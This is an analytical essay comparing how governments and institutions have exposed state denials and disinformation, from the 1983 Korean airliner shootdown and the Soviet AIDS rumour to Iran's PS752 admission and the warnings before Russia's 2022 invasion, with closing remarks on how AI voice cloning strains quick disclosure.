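On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory while flying from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow at first said its pilots had warned the plane off. But American and Japanese stations had recorded the pilots' radio traffic, and Washington published part of it. The Soviet Union acknowledged the shootdown on 6 September, the day the UN Security Council heard the tape, so early disclosure had ended the denial in five days.

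Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov then presented Moscow's fallback position at a press conference on 9 September, saying that the plane had been on an American spying mission. He also said that the Soviet pilot had tried to make radio contact and fired tracer shots, and that the airliner had its lights off. The pilot, Gennady Osipovich, admitted in 1991 that these claims were false and that the military had ordered him to lie, according to a history published by the CIA (1997). Soviet divers had also secretly recovered the flight recorders and planted a fake one for the US Navy to find. A memorandum to the Soviet leadership advised against admitting this, partly because the tapes tended to support the American account.

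The American account also had a serious fault. President Reagan said on 5 September that no pilot could have mistaken the plane for anything but an airliner, but by the day after the attack the CIA and the National Security Agency had concluded that the Soviets probably did not know it was an airliner. An American RC-135 spy plane had been flying nearby that night. *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (Grier, 2013) describes a Soviet air defence system close to chaos, with poor radar data and controllers who thought they were tracking the RC-135. Osipovich fired warning shots, but his armour-piercing shells left no visible trail.

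Alvin Snyder, who made the video that American diplomats showed the Security Council, later wrote that he had received only some of the pilots' words and none of the ground controllers'. Green Left's *US hid evidence on shooting down of Korean airliner* (1996) quotes him calling the result "powerful, effective and wrong". Reagan had told viewers that nobody recorded the Soviet ground transmissions, according to the text at the Reagan Library, but Snyder says American officials knew what was on the fuller tapes. A former American official defended the US case in The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*. The central charge stands, because the Soviet Union killed 269 people and lied about it, but the charge of knowing murder did not fit the intelligence, and the US never corrected it.

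Washington used the affair to press for bans on the Soviet airline Aeroflot and for more military spending. This strengthened a sincere belief in Moscow that the flight had been a provocation, and Soviet marshals were still saying so to Americans years later. The record became complete only after Yeltsin released the flight recorders. In 1993 ICAO concluded that the crew had failed to notice a wrong autopilot setting.

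### The AIDS rumour and a committee without a budget

The Soviet story that the US military had created the AIDS virus was a false accusation rather than a denial, but it prompted the best-documented government effort to expose a state disinformation campaign.

The story appeared in the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet Indian newspaper, in 1983 and in a Soviet weekly in 1985. East German intelligence promoted a pseudo-scientific paper by Jakob Segal, a retired biologist. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) reports that the claim ran in more than 80 countries and 30 languages in 1987, and that the CBS Evening News carried it on 30 March without any criticism.

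The Active Measures Working Group, formed in 1981, was a part-time committee of officials from the State Department, the FBI, the CIA and other American agencies. It had no budget of its own and took on only cases it could prove with material it was free to publish. According to *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012), hardly anyone read the group's 1987 report on Soviet methods until October, when Gorbachev waved a marked-up copy at Secretary of State George Shultz and complained that it was "nourishing hatred" for his country. Shultz, who had not read it, refused to apologise. On 30 October the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story that the United States had created AIDS, and the two sides later set up a fax line for complaints.

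Schoen and Lamb credit the group with a large effect, and in one place claim that it helped bankrupt the Soviet Union, which is hard to believe of a part-time committee. Their evidence suggests a narrower explanation. Gorbachev wanted arms control and better relations, and the United States was refusing to cooperate on AIDS research while the lie continued. Exposure gave him a reason to stop a campaign that had begun to do him more harm than good. A leader without those aims might never have read the same report.

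The disavowal did not stop the rumour from spreading. West German television broadcast a film featuring Segal three times in 1989, and a British channel showed it the next year. The historian Douglas Selvage, interviewed in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, says that South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, later came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including this one. By one estimate, the delay in treatment under his government contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. It is impossible to say how much of that to blame on the KGB, since Mbeki had other sources and some Americans had suspected their government before the KGB took up the idea.

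### Iran's three days

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 just after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American bases a few hours earlier and was expecting a counterattack. An officer mistook the airliner for an incoming threat, could not reach his commanders and fired twice.

*Anatomy of a lie*, a *New York Times* reconstruction published by Gulf News and based on interviews with Iranian officials, describes the next three days. Senior commanders knew within minutes that a missile had hit the plane. By that evening a secret committee had blamed human error, and commanders discussed saying nothing until experts had examined the flight recorders, which could take months. A military spokesman called talk of a missile "an absolute lie". Western governments said on Thursday that they had evidence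 of a missile, and Iranian officials called this psychological warfare. On Friday the commanders told President Hassan Rouhani the truth, and he threatened to resign unless Iran admitted it. The supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, ordered an admission, which came at seven the next morning. DFRLab's *Denial, denial, confession* (2020) found that officials and state media had repeated the same talking points for 72 hours.

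Rouhani's role is disputed. Ali Shamkhani, Iran's top security official when the jet was shot down, said in October 2025 that he had promptly told Rouhani about the downing, according to Iran International's *Ex-security chief says Rouhani knew of Ukrainian jet downing* (2025). Shamkhani also said some members of the security council had wanted to blame American electronic warfare. Both men have reputations to protect, as did the people who spoke to the *Times*.

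The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran warns European troops could be in danger* reported that the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, conceded within days that Iranians "were lied to". Yet the admission has not led to a legal settlement. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which lost citizens, brought a case before ICAO's council, and in March 2025 the council accepted that it had the power to hear the case. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice a month later, according to the court's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025), and the ICAO case is on hold until the court rules. The victims' families have had more success in changing the rules. The state where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, so Iran investigated its own missile strike. PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, published by the families'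 association, reports that ICAO has adopted an amendment on such conflicts of interest, to take effect in November 2028.

### Why Iran admitted and Russia did not

Each government, or forces it had armed, had shot down an airliner by mistake in a tense military situation. The best explanation for why Iran confessed and Russia did not is what each admission would have revealed. Everyone already knew that Iran had air defences around Tehran. Russia was denying that its forces were in eastern Ukraine, so admitting that it had supplied the launcher would have meant admitting to the intervention. DFRLab's *Iran’s confession over downing a passenger jet conjures Kremlin’s uncomfortable past* (2020) suggests that Moscow judged this worse than sanctions.

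Who the victims were also mattered. Many of those killed on PS752 were Iranians, including young scholars and winners of international science olympiads, and their families were in Iran asking questions. Most of the passengers on MH17 were Dutch, Malaysian or Australian. Iran's leadership was divided too, and its elected government, which had been repeating other people's lies, could threaten to expose them. Nobody in a comparable position in Moscow is known to have made such a threat.

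On the day Iran admitted shooting down Flight PS752, Margarita Simonyan, the editor of the Russian state broadcaster RT, wrote that a great country that makes a catastrophic mistake can follow one of two philosophies. It can deny everything for ever, or it can admit the mistake, as Iran had done. She said most responsible decision-makers she knew, including Russians, favoured denial. Russian outlets kept blaming the United States even after Iran's admission. A Sputnik article suggested that American decoys had confused Iranian radar, although the decoy it named could not have disguised a real airliner in that way.

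Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Iran's admission set off protests and was followed by legal claims, which may discourage the next accused government from confessing. Quick disclosure of evidence leads to an admission only where the accused government expects continued denial to do it more harm than confessing.

### Warning before the event

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments published intelligence about what they expected Russia to do. In early December American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader, and he replied that he was under Russian sanctions. On 3 February American officials said Russia had planned to film a fake Ukrainian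 attack, complete with corpses and actors playing mourners. When a reporter at the State Department asked for evidence, the spokesman offered none beyond the statement itself.

Many people were unconvinced, partly because of the Iraq war. Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged this when he told the Security Council on 17 February that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. France's military leadership doubted that Russia would attack and later conceded that the Americans were right. Ukraine's president played down the danger in public. Russian officials mocked the predictions when 16 February, a date that had appeared in the press, passed without an invasion.

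Two days later the separatist leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk released videos announcing an urgent evacuation because of a supposed Ukrainian offensive. Metadata in the files showed that the leaders had recorded the videos on 16 February. Few governments outside Russia and its allies accepted the pretext, and Western sanctions followed within days. CGSR's *Disinformation Workshop Summary*, from a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the effort successful but is unsure whether it will change American strategy permanently.

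The warnings did not deter the full-scale invasion, and it is hard to say how much they achieved, because the invasion would have discredited the pretext anyway. They were also credible partly because the invasion happened. Had Russia called off the attack, the US would have looked as wrong as it had been in 2003, even if its information was accurate. Nobody outside government has seen proof that anyone planned the film with the corpses. A government that uses this method risks having its next warning doubted if the predicted event doesn't happen.

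### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with the three main ones from earlier sections. The evidence is weakest in the column on belief, because hardly anyone surveyed undecided people before and after the institutional responses.

| Case | Authoritative record | Belief among the undecided | Consequences | End to the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katyn, 1940 | Complete in 1992, from Soviet archives | Not measured; Allied governments backed or tolerated the Soviet version in wartime | None for the killers | Partial in 1990, fuller in 1992; some Russians have revived it |
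| Flight 007, 1983 | 1993, by ICAO | Not measured; the overstated US version prevailed in the West | Aeroflot bans, support for US military spending | Shootdown admitted in five days; spying claim lasted years |
| AIDS rumour, 1983–87 | Scientific consensus on an African origin | Many people went on believing it | US withheld research cooperation | Official disavowal in 1987 |
| PS752, 2020 | Cause admitted; responsibility up the chain of command unclear | Little left to dispute about the cause | Protests; international cases unresolved | Three days |
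| Invasion warnings, 2022 | The invasion confirmed the main prediction | Not measured; several allied governments doubted until it began | Quick sanctions; no deterrence | None |
| MH17, 2014 | Findings from 2015 to 2025 | Divided by television channel in the one early survey | Three life sentences in absence; no compensation from Russia | None |
| Douma, 2018 | 2023, by the OPCW's attribution team | Not measured | No trial of the alleged perpetrators | Russia still denies; Assad has fallen |
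| Bucha, 2022 | Dates within a day, responsibility within months | Not measured | UN members suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council | None |

Investigators established a good record in nearly every case, but a denial ended only when leaders came to see it as a burden, as Gorbachev did twice and Khamenei once. The record still mattered because it gave leaders something to concede. Yeltsin could hand over the execution order only because Khrushchev had left it in the file.

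### What each kind of response can do

Standing investigative bodies that can name a culprit are the best at producing a record. In Syria, the OPCW's attribution team named a culprit for the Douma chemical attack, but no body with that power ever examined the Ghouta attack. A standing body can also open an investigation without a new vote, and a Security Council veto cannot shut it down.

Joint criminal inquiries can go further, because they can lead to a trial with defence lawyers. Their membership can expose them to charges of bias, as Ukraine's place in the MH17 team did. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has published a report for practitioners on how the European Court of Human Rights handled the evidence in the MH17 case, so later inquiries may at least be able to copy the methods.

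Early disclosure has the best record for ending a flat denial, as in 1983 and 2020. Withholding evidence prolongs denials. The United States gave the MH17 investigators classified satellite images but never published them, and in January 2020 a senior Russian legislator, Konstantin Kosachev, was still arguing that Washington hid the images because they showed Ukraine's guilt. Agencies have a fair reason to keep such material secret, which is to protect their satellites and informants, but the public then has to take their word. Flight 007 shows that officials may also release only the parts that suit them.

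Exposing an operation shows who is behind its claims, which rebutting each claim does not. But exposure usually comes late. American authorities seized the WarOnFakes website in September 2024, two and a half years after Russia's ministries used it during the Bucha dispute.

Advance warnings seem to work when they are specific. In 2022 people heard what kind of pretext to expect and then saw one. Ternovski and colleagues found that general warnings lead people to doubt genuine footage as well.

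Fact-checking is the most studied response, but its results are modest. Schiff and colleagues found that it undid the small gain in support that politicians got from a false denial. Hoes and colleagues found that it can also weaken belief in true information. Fact-checks matter more for the evidence they produce, such as a geolocated photograph, which editors, courts and later fact-checkers can reuse.

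The European Union's ban on Russian state broadcasters is the most contested of these measures. From 2 March 2022 it prohibited anyone in the EU from carrying RT and Sputnik, on air or online. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 700,000 tweets and found that the ban reduced pro-Russian slant among users who had interacted with the two outlets. The effect disappeared within about two weeks, apparently because other pro-Russian accounts posted more. The study covers only Twitter, and what people tweeted may differ from what they believed.

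Critics object that governments, not judges, chose which media to ban, and that Europeans can judge Russian claims only if they can read them. In July 2022 the EU's General Court rejected RT France's challenge, holding that the ban was proportionate because it was temporary and RT's journalists could still do research and interviews. The ban was still in force in May 2024, when the EU extended it to RIA Novosti and Rossiyskaya Gazeta, among others. Russia responded by blocking 81 European media outlets. It would probably have restricted them anyway, but the ban let Moscow describe its own censorship as retaliation. A two-week effect is a small benefit by comparison. The stronger defence of the ban is that a foreign state at war has no right to broadcast licences, an argument that does not depend on whether the ban changes anyone's mind.

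The Active Measures Working Group avoided the whole objection because it removed nothing. It published its own case and let others answer.

### Money, enforcement and closed offices

Establishing the truth about MH17 has been expensive. The Dutch government has spent more than €220 million on the disaster, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026), or about €740,000 for each person killed. The total covers much more than answering Russian claims, but a poorer country that lost as many citizens could not have spent that much. The Netherlands has so far recovered nothing from Russia.

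Russia also does not pay the compensation it already owes. *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Grigory Vaypan, puts Russia's debt under judgments of the European Court of Human Rights at more than €3.3 billion, including interest. Russia owes this to more than 50,000 people, about 18,000 of them applicants from Russia. The total does not yet include any compensation for the war in Ukraine or for MH17.

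On 30 September 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs, proposed collecting the debt through a fund that would recover Russian state assets and distribute them to successful applicants, and through enforcement in national courts. European countries have immobilised most of some €260 billion in Russian central bank reserves since 2022, and the existing debt is little more than one per cent of the immobilised money. Vaypan argues that the court provides the strongest legal basis yet for using these reserves, because Russia had accepted its authority. However, the assembly can only make recommendations, and the governments that would have to act have mostly just recorded what Russia owes. Seizing a state's reserves would also set a precedent that other governments could use against European assets.

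Institutions that counter disinformation can disappear before the campaigns they study end. The Active Measures Working Group declined after 1987. Secretary of State George Shultz apparently ordered its reports stopped, Congress moved the work to another agency, and closing it after the Soviet collapse saved the cost of about two staff. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration cut the offices at the State Department, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that shared information with companies about foreign influence operations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said his department's office had worked to silence Americans. Critics of such offices had long complained that officials pressed social media companies to remove lawful posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over this because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without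 deciding whether the complaint was justified. The complaint is a stronger reason to keep officials out of platforms' decisions about what to remove than to stop them from publishing what they know about Russian or Chinese operations.

Courts are exposed to the same political pressure. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and for Vladimir Putin. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. The US position, that the court has no authority over countries that never joined it, is a serious legal argument that Russia also makes. But the sanctions freeze the officials' property and bar American companies and citizens from providing services to them, including some who might otherwise supply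 evidence or technical help. This benefits governments accused of crimes, even if they had no part in the decision.

### Responses that depend on speed

AI puts the most strain on responses that have to reach people before they make up their minds, fact-checking most of all. An Indian influencer needed only one sentence to claim that a photograph of the Minab graves was taken in Indonesia, while fact-checkers had to trace the photograph and match the cemetery to a map.

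Voice cloning has made early disclosure harder to rely on. In 1983 Moscow gave up its first story once the world had heard a Soviet pilot's voice. A government that published such an intercept today would have to show that the voice wasn't cloned, and its opponent could challenge the recording within minutes. It would help to release the original file with its provenance, and to have a second government publish its own recording if it had also been listening, as both the United States and Japan were in 1983.

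Officials already struggled to make specific warnings accurate when they had to predict only one staged film. If a state can generate a different pretext for each audience, officials will more often warn about the wrong one and will be tempted to issue general warnings instead.

Investigators and courts are less vulnerable to these campaigns. Their work already takes years, so denials in the first week hardly delay them, although AI will give them more files to authenticate and more objections to hear. They can also use evidence other than recordings, such as the chemical traces at Douma, which an image generator could not have produced.
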